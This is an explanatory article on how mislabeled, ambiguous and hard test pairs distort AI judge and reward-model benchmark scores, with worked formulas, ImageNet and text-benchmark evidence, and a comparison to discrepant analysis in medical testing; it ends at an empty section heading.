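# Hard, Ambiguous or Mislabeled: Checking the Test Pairs That AI Judges Fail

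## What a judge test pair is and what can be wrong with its label

An AI judge is a language model that decides which of two responses to a prompt is better, or whether a single response is correct. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive at the scale of current model comparisons. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges are used to rank models, provide feedback for training them, and pick the best of several answers when a model is in use.

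A reward model is a judge that gives each response a numerical score, and developers usually build it to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, people first compare pairs of responses. The reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also mention using reward models to filter training data.

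Reward models commonly rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability. If response 1 gets the reward r₁ and response 2 gets r₂, then

P(people prefer response 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability that one response is preferred over the other depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about 73%, and a gap of 0.01 gives it 50.25%. Training adjusts the reward model to give the responses people preferred the higher probability.

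### Pairs, gold labels and accuracy

Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with answers attached. In most judge benchmarks, each item is a pair made up of one prompt and two responses, with one response marked as better. That mark is the gold label. Researchers call the marked response "chosen" and the other "rejected", whether or not a person chose between them.

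A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the marked response. For reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, use a formula that comes to this:

Accuracy = (pairs where r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all pairs)

A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. Random guessing scores about 50%, so that is the baseline for any result on pairs.

On some benchmarks, random guessing scores below 50%. In most of RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the one right response among four, so guessing scores 25%. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues show each pair to the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses because order often sways the verdict. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the judge gets no credit. A judge that guesses at random each time will therefore score about 25%, and a judge that always picks the first response will score zero. PandaLM, an early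 judge built on a small open model, scored 13% on JudgeBench. Inconsistent or tied verdicts alone could produce such a low score, so it doesn't necessarily mean that PandaLM prefers wrong answers.

All of these calculations assume that the gold label is right.

### Where gold labels come from

The three main sources of gold labels are human preference, a reference answer or automatic test, and a rule for constructing pairs by deliberately making one response worse.

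The obvious way to label a pair is to ask people to read both responses and pick the one they prefer, but labelers often disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that agreement between annotators was 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two earlier collections of preferences, where random picks would have produced 50%. Many of those pairs had no better response, and the label recorded somebody's taste, perhaps for a longer answer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that such disagreement caps accuracy on some older preference sets at 60 to 70%. Tan and colleagues argue that on difficult questions, crowdworkers short of time and expertise will favour the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. Some benchmark builders use an AI model instead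 of people, which is cheaper, but the labels then reflect that model's biases and blind spots.

A label based on a reference answer doesn't depend on taste. Tan and colleagues start from exam questions with known answers, sample several responses from a single model, GPT-4o, and pair one that reaches the known answer with one that doesn't. For programming problems, they run the code on automatic tests. An error in the answer key can make the label wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use statistics to search for suspect labels, and they give an example from JudgeBench. A hawk at a height of 180 m drops its prey, which falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, and the question asks for the length of the path. The correct answer is 209.1 m. Both responses in the pair are wrong, but the gold label marks the one that says 198.7 m as better than the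 one that says 202.7 m, because an earlier dataset, MMLU-Pro, had the wrong option in its key. Even without calculus, one can show that 198.7 m is too short. The prey lands 90 m away horizontally, so the straight line from start to finish is about 201 m long, and no curve between the two points can be shorter.

The rule used to build a pair sets its label before anyone compares the responses. For the chat portion of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o write a correct answer and then prompt it to add factual errors to that answer. Zeng and colleagues often take an instruction, find or generate a similar one that asks for something else, and pair a response to the original, which is labeled better, with a response to the similar one. In one group of pairs, a weaker model writes the response to the original instruction, so the judge has to reject a response that tends to read better.

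The rule fails when the sabotaged response is good anyway. Land and Bikel describe a pair from this group in which a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The chosen response offers little advice beyond recommending a smooth surface and a compatible material. The rejected response, apparently written for a question about warping, suggests glue stick, a hotter print bed and a wider base for the print. Loose prints and warped prints have overlapping causes, so the rejected response is the one a user would want. Zeng and colleagues examined all their pairs by hand but evidently missed this one.

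Five benchmarks come up again and again in research on judges, and most of them mix these sources:

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 pairs, whose labels come from ratings, from pitting a strong model against a weak one, from rules about when to refuse, and from known correct answers and code.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests six skills from factuality to mathematics, and its labels come from AI judges, checking programs, majority votes among sampled answers, and construction rules, with people verifying part of the result.
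- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, tests whether judges can tell correct from incorrect answers on 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels from answer keys and automatic tests.
- RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore differences of style, with labels from injected errors, answer keys, code tests and rules about when a model should refuse.
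- LLMBar, by Zeng and colleagues, tests whether judges recognise the response that follows the instruction, on 419 pairs that its authors labeled themselves, mostly by constructing the worse response on purpose.

### Hard, mislabeled and ambiguous pairs

When a judge disagrees with a gold label, the judge may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the comparison may have no right answer.

A hard pair has a gold label that is right and defensible, but judges often miss it. Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One response describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the other is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, a gap that the Bradley–Terry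 formula converts to about a 50% chance of preferring the correct response. A longer version of the incorrect response scored 4.66, beating the correct one. The gold label is defensible, although a physicist might object that the cat and the radioactive atom in its box do become entangled. "Both alive and dead" describes superposition, so a response that offers it as the meaning of entanglement is wrong.

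A mislabeled pair has a gold label that names the worse response. Land and Bikel give an example from the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, in which a user asks about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen response lists thirteen norms, most of them generic, such as greetings and business cards. The seventh is that "women are expected to take the lead in business meetings". Land and Bikel call this a reversal of the actual norm, since Japanese business culture is strongly hierarchical and male-dominated. The rejected response is short and accurate, advising respect for hierarchy, formal titles, punctuality and care with criticism. The label comes from GPT-4's ratings of the responses on a scale of 1 to 10. In this part of RewardBench, the chosen responses scored 7 or 8 and the rejected ones 5 or 6. GPT-4 apparently rewarded the length of the list and overlooked the false item. A judge is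 right to mark the list down for that item, even if the other twelve norms are usable, because a visitor who relied on it would misread who leads the meeting.

An ambiguous pair has no single defensible answer. Another prompt in the same section asks for a creative slogan for a typical environmental organisation. The chosen response is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". Land and Bikel see only a difference of taste between them. The pair comes from LLMBar, where ChatGPT wrote the second slogan for a reworded instruction. The label therefore has some support, since wildlife is a narrower cause than the environment, but this is a weak reason to count a judge wrong.

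The prompt can also be ambiguous. In a school arithmetic problem that Land and Bikel discuss, a man hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the second costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. If each later hour costs twice the first paid one, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75. The answer key lists $75, but most models choose $105.

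A contestable label is a gold label that is wrong or belongs to an ambiguous pair. Accuracy doesn't distinguish contestable labels from hard pairs, because a judge that picks the rejected response is marked wrong in every case.

### What contestable labels do to a score

The direct cost falls on judges that were right. Suppose a judge picks the truly better response in a share a of pairs, a share e of the gold labels is wrong, and the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the benchmark's. The judge then matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong:

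Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The wrong labels shrink the real gap of ten points between the last two judges to eight, because they lower a better judge's score more and don't lower a guessing judge's score at all. Ambiguous pairs make scores even less informative, since even a perfect judge can match their labels only by luck.

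Under these assumptions, wrong labels shrink the differences between judges but don't change their expected ranking. But the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is doubtful. In the etiquette example, a judge that shares GPT-4's weakness for long lists gets the point, while a judge that checks the facts loses it. If enough labels favor the same kind of mistake, the worse judge can score higher.

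Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the preference labels that their method had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. This makes its score suspect. The labels may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because Skywork has not released the model's training data. Either way, the model gains points by agreeing with labels that stronger models tend to reject.

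The effect on training is less direct. A team that picks its reward model by benchmark score may pick one that has learned the benchmark's errors, and in RLHF the assistant learns whatever the reward model scores highly. The same flawed pairs can also end up in training data, where some do more harm than others. Land and Bikel suggest that ambiguous pairs make poor test items but may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples. A consistent bias, such as a preference for length over truth, would not average out.

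It is hard to say how much this affects the finished assistant. Liu and colleagues report that scores on RM-Bench correlate strongly with the performance of the models trained afterwards. But Malik and colleagues find that performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the assistant come from different model families, so even an accurate benchmark score would not be enough to choose a reward model for training.

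## Why the pairs that judges fail contain more wrong labels

Even when a benchmark has few wrong labels overall, they can make up a large share of the pairs that judges fail. A good judge nearly always picks the better response, so it rarely fails a pair that is labeled correctly and nearly always fails one that is mislabeled.

When models score too well on a test, benchmark builders often use a failure screen, a rule that keeps only the items that one or more models get wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports results on a hard subset of 245 items, out of 2,092, on which at least one of seven judges erred. Error enrichment is the rise in the share of wrong labels among the items that a failure screen keeps.

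### Failures of a single judge

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, none of them ambiguous, and 3% of its gold labels are wrong. A judge picks the worse response on 30% of pairs, whether or not the label is correct. On the 970 correctly labeled pairs, it makes 291 mistakes. On the 30 mislabeled pairs, it picks the better response 21 times, and each of these counts as a failure. Wrong labels therefore account for 21 of the 312 failures, or about 7%.

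In general, if e is again the share of wrong gold labels and d is the judge's true error rate, then

Share of failures with a wrong label = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d]

The term e(1 − d) stands for mislabeled pairs on which the judge is right, and (1 − e)d for correctly labeled pairs on which it is wrong. The same 1,000 pairs look very different when the judge is better:

| Judge's true error rate | Failures on correct labels | Failures on wrong labels | Share with a wrong label |
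|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 291 | 21 | 7% |
| 5% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 29.7 | 75% |

Failures on wrong labels rise only from 21 to about 30, because there are only 30 wrong labels, while the judge's real mistakes drop from 291 to about 10. The two counts are equal when the judge's error rate matches the benchmark's label error rate, which is 3% here. So a label error rate that hardly matters for a weak judge can account for most of a strong judge's failures. Wrong labels are much rarer among the judge's successes. If the judge's error rate were 5%, only 1.5 of its 923 successes would have a wrong label.

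The formula assumes that the judge is as accurate on mislabeled pairs as on all others. If the judge makes the same mistake as the labeler, as one with GPT-4's preference for long lists would, the pair does not count as a failure, and the formula overstates the enrichment. The formula understates the enrichment when the wrong label is a clerical error on an easy pair, because nearly every competent judge will fail that pair.

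### Failures that several judges share

A screen that requires several judges to fail seems safer, since one judge's bad luck can't get a pair in. For wrong labels it is worse. Suppose that k judges all have the error rate d and that their errors are independent. All of them fail a correctly labeled pair with probability dᵏ and a mislabeled one with probability (1 − d)ᵏ, so

Share of survivors with a wrong label = e(1 − d)ᵏ / [e(1 − d)ᵏ + (1 − e)dᵏ]

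With e = 3% and d = 30%, the share of wrong labels is about 28% among pairs that three judges all fail and 68% among pairs that five all fail. Before any screening, the odds that a label is wrong are 3 to 97. Each judge that fails the pair multiplies those odds by (1 − d)/d, which is about 2.3 when d is 30%. When d is 5%, the factor is 19, so failures by just two judges raise the share of wrong labels to 92%.

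On the subset that three judges failed, where 28% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 72%. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that the judge fails more than a quarter of hard pairs. On the subset that five judges failed, a perfect judge scores 32%, while a coin flip scores 50%. Once more than half of the labels are wrong, better judges tend to get lower scores.

A single wrong reference answer can produce such a reversal. In one item described in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the reference answer was wrong, so the language model Qwen3-32B lost the point after answering 6 in all 20 runs, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got it after answering 12 in all 20.

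Screening for pairs that every judge fails also picks up ambiguous pairs, though at a lower rate than mislabeled ones. If each judge matches the label of an ambiguous pair half the time, three judges will all fail it 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a correctly labeled pair and 34.3% for a mislabeled one. Land and Bikel found both mislabeled items and matters of taste among 27 items that every generative model in their panel failed.

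### When judges make the same mistakes

The figures of 28% and 68% hold only if judges make errors independently, but real judges are trained on overlapping data and share biases, such as a preference for longer responses. If judges tend to fail the same correctly labeled pairs, more of those pairs remain after the screen, so a smaller share of the remaining pairs have wrong labels.

Suppose that a quarter of all pairs are tricky and that each judge gets 90% of these wrong, but only 10% of the others. The average error rate is still 30%, but three judges all fail about 18% of the correctly labeled pairs, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. Wrong labels then make up about 8.5% of the pairs that all three fail, instead of 28%. Adding two more judges leaves this share at 8.5%, whereas with independent errors it would rise to 68%. The share stays flat because the pairs that every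 judge fails are by then mostly tricky pairs and mislabeled easy ones, and another judge would fail both kinds equally often. If all judges err on exactly the same pairs, the share stays at the single judge's 7%.

Shared mistakes are easy to find. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) examines the problems that models most often fail, after ruling out mismatches caused by reordered values, flipped signs or different units. Each problem had 48 runs, three for each of 16 model configurations. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 runs returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote among models would have put that value in the answer key. On another, about the density of water vapour, 21 runs left out the same term.

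*From Small to Large* (2026) interprets such agreement the opposite way. When models agree against the answer key, it treats the question as possibly defective rather than difficult. It reports 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study missed, and shows three of them. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and another has a garbled correct option. In the third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse.

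The gravity problem is a counterexample to that rule. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, or the models may have learned the same mistake. Their agreement is a good reason to recheck the item, and the medical paper recommends only that, because no clinician had reviewed its questions.

### A test on relabeled photographs

Measuring error enrichment directly requires a benchmark in which people have re-checked every label, including the labels of items that models get right. People have done this twice for ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to test image classifiers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used both relabelings to run hundreds of failure screens and count the wrong labels among the items that remained.

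The test covers the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. In the first relabeling, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. In the second, ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Guo relies mainly on ReImageNet and counts a label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to its class. By this rule, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% under ReaL. The two relabelings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so it is uncertain which labels are wrong.

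Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images and used 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet labels, to build the main screens. Four shares describe any screen: π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that survive, c the share of wrongly labeled images that survive, and θ the share of survivors with a wrong label. They obey

θ = πc / f

This identity is Bayes' rule, and it holds for any screen on any benchmark. The formula for judges is the special case in which π is e and c is (1 − d)ᵏ. A screen does harm when wrongly labeled items survive it more often than the average item, because θ is then larger than π.

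On ImageNet, the images that classifiers get wrong are more likely to have wrong labels. One ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gets about a quarter of the set wrong, and 28% of these images have a wrong label. All 66 classifiers fail on 1,892 images. Among the 1,833 of these on which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision, 61% have a wrong label (69% under ReaL). Solving the identity for c shows that all 66 classifiers fail on about 21% of all wrongly labeled images, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones.

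Another 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labeled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% are correctly labeled photographs of a single object for which no classifier names anything that is present. A builder who used this screen to find hard images would get about eight other images for each hard one.

About 700 of the images that all 66 classifiers fail are correctly labeled. If the classifiers erred independently, there would be almost none, because even the weakest gets more than half of all images right. Their errors are therefore strongly correlated, yet most of the images they all fail are still mislabeled.

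The results also fit the prediction that failures get less trustworthy as models improve. For AlexNet, an early classifier with 56.5% accuracy, 18% of apparent mistakes are on images with wrong labels, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66. Guo notes that this is largely the same finding as before, because a model's error rate is the share of images that its own screen keeps.

But some images are hard even when their labels are correct. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong. These models scored 22% on average, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Guo then kept only the 444 images that, according to both relabelings, show only the labeled class. The same models scored 44% on these, still far below their 79% on the full validation set.

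### How well a screen's strictness predicts the damage

Guo also asks whether a builder could predict the share of wrong labels from the share of items that survive. Fitted to the screens of the 66 classifiers, except those that rely on zoomed crops, a single curve comes to roughly

θ ≈ 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47)

so each time the number of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. For a screen that keeps a quarter of the images, the curve gives 28%, which is what Guo measured for ResNet-50. For the screen that all 66 must fail, it gives about 68%, somewhat above the measured 61%. The growth also depends on how a builder tightens the screen. Requiring more models to fail raises the share by a factor of 1.34 per halving, while giving one model more attempts on different crops raises it by 1.49. For predictions, Guo mainly uses a separate curve for each type of screen.

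These curves worked well for 36 classifiers of two other kinds, with an average miss of 2.4 percentage points. But those classifiers saw the same photographs, so this mostly shows that the choice of model matters little. Tests that changed the images or the rules gave mixed results:

| Screen | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule (four models fail) | 41.4% | 41.5% |
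| ImageNet-Hard's rule (one model fails on 324 zoomed crops) | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule (one model, choosing among 200 classes, fails on ten crops) | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The first three rows come from applying other benchmarks' published rules to ImageNet's validation images, whose labels have been re-checked. They don't measure how many labels are wrong in the released benchmarks.

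The prediction was far off for ImageNet-A's rule because the rule lets a model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. The model can't confuse an object with any of the other 800, which removes many failures on correctly and wrongly labeled images alike. The rule therefore keeps fewer images and looks strict, but it is no more selective for wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction came within 4 points of the measurement.

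The curve is off in the other direction on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The strictest screens, built from highly accurate classifiers, keep between 13 and 36 images. About half of these are mislabeled, even though only 0.8% of the labels in the full set are wrong. Guo suggests that such classifiers misclassify so few correctly labeled images that the mislabeled ones make up a large share of those kept. The formula behaves the same way when d is small.

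Guo, the study's sole author, states that AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction and review. The code and data have not been released, so nobody else can check the counts yet. Guo did choose the screens and prediction methods before looking at the results for the new classifiers, and marks the analyses added afterwards, including the explanations for ImageNet-A and CIFAR-10.

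### Disputed answers in place of wrong ones

Guo's test on VQA v2 is closer to the problem of ambiguous pairs. This benchmark consists of questions about photographs, each with ten human answers, and the most common answer becomes the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. For one question about what a man is doing, the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten gave. Others wrote "examining", "science" or "fixing something". One model answered "examining specimen" and failed.

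In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% have a disputed answer. Among the questions that a single model fails, the share is typically 44%. It is 59% among those that three models fail and 66% among those that all six tested models fail. Guo applied the curve from ImageNet without refitting it, and it predicts these shares with an average error of 1.6 percentage points.

The match is surprisingly close, but it depends on the scoring. Guo's screens accept only the official answer, while VQA's rule also accepts any answer that at least three annotators gave. Under a rule similar to VQA's, the average miss grows to 7.9 points. Disagreement about an answer also isn't evidence that the answer is wrong, since the two people who saw a worm may have looked more closely.

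The measure can also miss disagreement on yes/no questions, which matters for pairs because they too have two possible answers. Only 0.2% of yes/no questions count as disputed, and only 1% of those that all six models fail. With two possible answers, the more common one nearly always gets at least five of the ten votes, so an evenly split question counts as undisputed. A majority-vote label on a pair can hide disagreement in the same way, unless one checks the size of the majority.

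### Screened benchmarks without enrichment

Two released benchmarks show no enrichment, although their builders selected items that fool models.

ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and that people then selected as clear pictures of a single object. Guo asked one volunteer to check 200 of the released images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 images that the volunteer could decide on, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5 to 16%). That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, and the interval also includes the 6.5% that ReImageNet gives for ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

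The evidence is limited, though. The volunteer marked 60 images as unclear, and the share of wrong labels would be 7% if all of those labels were right and 37% if all were wrong. Guo had also mixed in known wrong labels as a control. The volunteer missed 4 of the 14 that they had not marked unclear, and correcting for these misses raises the estimate to 14%. The result is best read as showing no measurable enrichment of wrong labels.

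AdVQA is the stronger counterexample. People wrote its questions about photographs to fool a model, and Guo expected more disputed answers than in VQA v2. Measured the same way, the share was 10.5% in AdVQA and 19.2% in VQA v2. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to two more annotators, with a third to break ties, and kept it only if at least two of them considered it answerable from the image. Guo attributes the lower share to this check, but proposed that explanation after seeing the numbers. The two benchmarks also use partly different photographs, and writing questions to fool a model differs from filtering existing ones. Still, AdVQA shows that a benchmark can be built from model failures without having a larger share of disputed answers.

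People filtered both benchmarks, but human filtering can still leave many wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. Guo matched about half of the released images to their ImageNet originals. Of the matched images with a decided annotation, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. The two estimates use different definitions of a wrong label. Filtering may have worked better for ImageNet-A and AdVQA because annotators had to approve each item, while an item stayed in ImageNet-Hard unless somebody objected to it, but nobody has tested this explanation.

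Correcting the many wrong labels changed the top of the ranking only slightly. Guo re-scored all 103 models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places, and the best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of that model's former errors, 26% became correct, but 13% of its former successes became errors because it had named objects that were not in the image. The size of the change depends heavily on whether the old, wrong answer still counts. A method that adds the corrected classes but still accepts the original label raised the best score from 62.5% to 70.5%.

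### From photographs to pairs

The identity θ = πc/f applies to judge benchmarks as it does to photographs. If judges fail mislabeled pairs more often than correctly labeled ones, selecting the pairs they fail raises the share of wrong labels. Any judge that picks the better response more often than chance in both groups meets this condition. Guo's results show that the effect can be large even when the models share many mistakes.

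The numbers themselves don't carry over, mainly because a pair has only two possible answers. A classifier that misreads a mislabeled photograph will usually still disagree with the wrong label, since it has hundreds of other classes to choose from. A judge that misreads a mislabeled pair picks the response the benchmark wrongly marks as better, so it is scored as correct and the pair drops out of the screen. Five independent judges that each err 30% of the time will all fail only 17% of mislabeled pairs. This limits enrichment when the judges are weak but makes little difference when they are strong, because strong judges rarely misread the pair.

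Wrong labels are also easier to define for photographs, where a label is wrong if the object isn't there. The label of a pair is a comparison between two responses, and many comparisons are close. Guo counts a photograph of several objects as correctly labeled if the labeled one is among them, but no similar rule settles whether a pair's label is correct when both responses are acceptable. We can't learn from vision results how many judge failures fall on pairs of that kind, so people have to re-read the pairs to find out.

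### Evidence from text benchmarks

Guo lists a companion paper on the answer keys of text benchmarks as in preparation, and it does not appear to be public yet. The existing evidence on text is less direct because it measures annotator disagreement or missing information rather than verified errors.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) raised this concern earlier in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They studied AFLite, a method that removes the test items that simple classifiers can solve using a given model's internal representation of the text. They ran it with 18 models on four benchmarks. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five crowdworkers had labeled each test item in these two benchmarks, and an item was included only if at least three labels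 matched.

Filtering with a stronger model left items on which the crowdworkers had agreed less, and it made the test much harder. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of models depended on the filter, and a model usually dropped several places when it and the filter were built on the same pretrained model.

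Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They also offered a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings, which is that small differences are enough to reorder models when all of them score close to chance. The models are far weaker than current ones, so the study is mainly useful as an early sign that selecting items models fail tends to pick out items that people disagree about.

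In a more recent case from finance, *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 10,198 multiple-choice questions modeled on the CFA and FRM, two professional qualifications. All 17 failed the same 188 questions. Of these, 141 (75%) lacked information needed to answer them, such as a table or a case description that several questions had shared in the original material. Across the benchmark, 2,573 questions (25%) had this defect. The questions that all 17 models failed made up 5.5% of the incomplete questions and 0.6% of the complete ones, a ratio of about nine to one.

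Hard questions in general were often incomplete. Before classifying the whole set, Lin and colleagues checked by hand 30 questions from each of three difficulty bands, defined by how many models answered correctly. They found 1 incomplete question in the easy band, 5 in the medium and 17 in the hard. They later re-checked every hard question by hand and used an automatic labeler for the rest. The labeler had agreed with the manual check on 88 of the 90 sampled questions, so the difference in method can't explain a gap this large.

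When a question is missing its table, the marked answer may well still be right for someone who has the table. Reviewers with training in finance had examined every question and corrected 36 keys before any model took the test. But a model's failure on such a question is weak evidence about its reasoning. A judge comparing two answers to the question faces much the same problem as with an ambiguous pair, unless it can tell from the answers themselves which one is wrong.

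The 47 complete questions that every model failed are more likely to be hard, although their answer keys may still contain errors that the reviewers missed. On 41 of the 188 questions, all 17 models chose the same wrong option. Lin and colleagues point out that examiners base wrong options on plausible mistakes, which would draw many models to the same one. They also found signs of a bias toward certain positions. The first option was correct for 44.7% of the 188 questions, compared with 29.9% of all questions, while the models most often chose the second. Where such a bias caused the failure, the answer key was correct.

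Some text benchmarks also produce false failures through grading errors, which pairs mostly avoid. Experts who re-graded physics problems for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separated these errors from the mistakes of models and benchmarks. Grading errors mostly occur when a scoring program fails to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. They can't explain the failures on the 188 finance questions, because every model returned a readable option letter on each one.

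Defective items can account for a small share of incorrect responses when nobody has screened the items for failures. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in Korean, sorted 5,808 incorrect responses by cause and attributed 342 of them, about 6%, to wrong answer keys, typing errors, or ambiguous or duplicate options. Almost all the rest were the models' own mistakes, such as gaps in knowledge or answers in an invalid format.

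## How to re-check disputed labels without favouring the judge

When a judge and a gold label disagree, people have to re-read the pair to find out which is right. This is called re-adjudication. If they re-check only the pairs that the judge failed, correct any labels they find wrong and score the judge again, its score can rise but never fall, even if they decide by flipping coins.

### Why re-checking only the failures inflates the score

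In this example, the benchmark again has 1,000 pairs, 30 of them mislabeled and none ambiguous, but this time the judge picks the better response on 90% of pairs, whether or not the label is right. The judge disagrees with the label on 97 correctly labeled pairs and 27 mislabeled ones, and a team re-checks only those 124 pairs. The last four columns of the table count the pairs on which the judge gets credit.

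| | Pairs | Original labels | Perfect re-check | Re-checker errs on 20% | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label right, judge right | 873 | 873 | 873 | 873 | 873 |
| Label right, judge wrong | 97 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 48.5 |
| Label wrong, judge right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| Label wrong, judge wrong | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge's score | 1,000 | 87.6% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 93.8% |

The judge's true accuracy is 90%. A perfect re-check of the disputed labels overestimates it by 0.3 points, because the judge is still marked correct on three pairs where it and the label are both wrong. Those pairs aren't re-checked because the judge and the label agree.

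The re-checker's own mistakes also favour the judge. At a 20% error rate, which is plausible for pairs that are hard to judge, the re-checker wrongly sides with the judge on 19.4 pairs and wrongly upholds the label on only 5.4, because the judge is wrong in most of the disputes. The re-checker changes 41 labels, but 19.4 of those were right before, so the number of wrong labels in the benchmark falls only from 30 to about 28.

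The new labels are also unfair to other judges. Suppose a second judge is just as accurate but errs on different pairs, and nobody re-checks its failures. Both judges score 87.6% on the original labels, but on the labels from the 20% re-check, the first scores 91.7% and the second 87.8%.

### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and argued about it in the late 1990s. New tests that amplify DNA could detect chlamydia infections that cell culture, the established reference test, might miss. Laboratories ran further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates are too high, even if a perfect test settles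 the discrepancies.

Green, Black and Johnson examined the criticism in 1998 by comparing discrepant analysis with the practical alternative of trusting culture results. Defenders of the method claimed that it usually gave less biased estimates of specificity (the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears) than culture did. Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* (1999), whose subtitle calls the method biased and unscientific. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), Lipman and Astles found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests involved.

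The defenders' comparison is fair. In the 1,000-pair example, the original labels understate the judge's score by 2.4 points, while a re-check that gets 20% of the disputes wrong overstates it by 1.7 points. Above an error rate of about 30%, the re-check is no longer closer than the original labels.

It loses the advantage much sooner if the judge and the labels share mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through a case with 220 people. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test then agrees with the new test on 8 of the 9 discrepancies, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about 7 of the 211 people on whom they agree, so the new test is right for only 212 people, or 96.4%. Re-checking only the discrepancies turned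 an estimate that was half a point too low into one that is three points too high. The same could happen on a benchmark whose labels come from an AI model that shares the judge's biases.

FDA advises laboratories to report the original comparison and never to overwrite it with the third test's results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) follows this advice, investigating discrepancies without using them to recalculate performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* still follows the older practice of recalculating, reporting that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after further tests on 62 discrepant results.

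### Choosing which pairs to re-check

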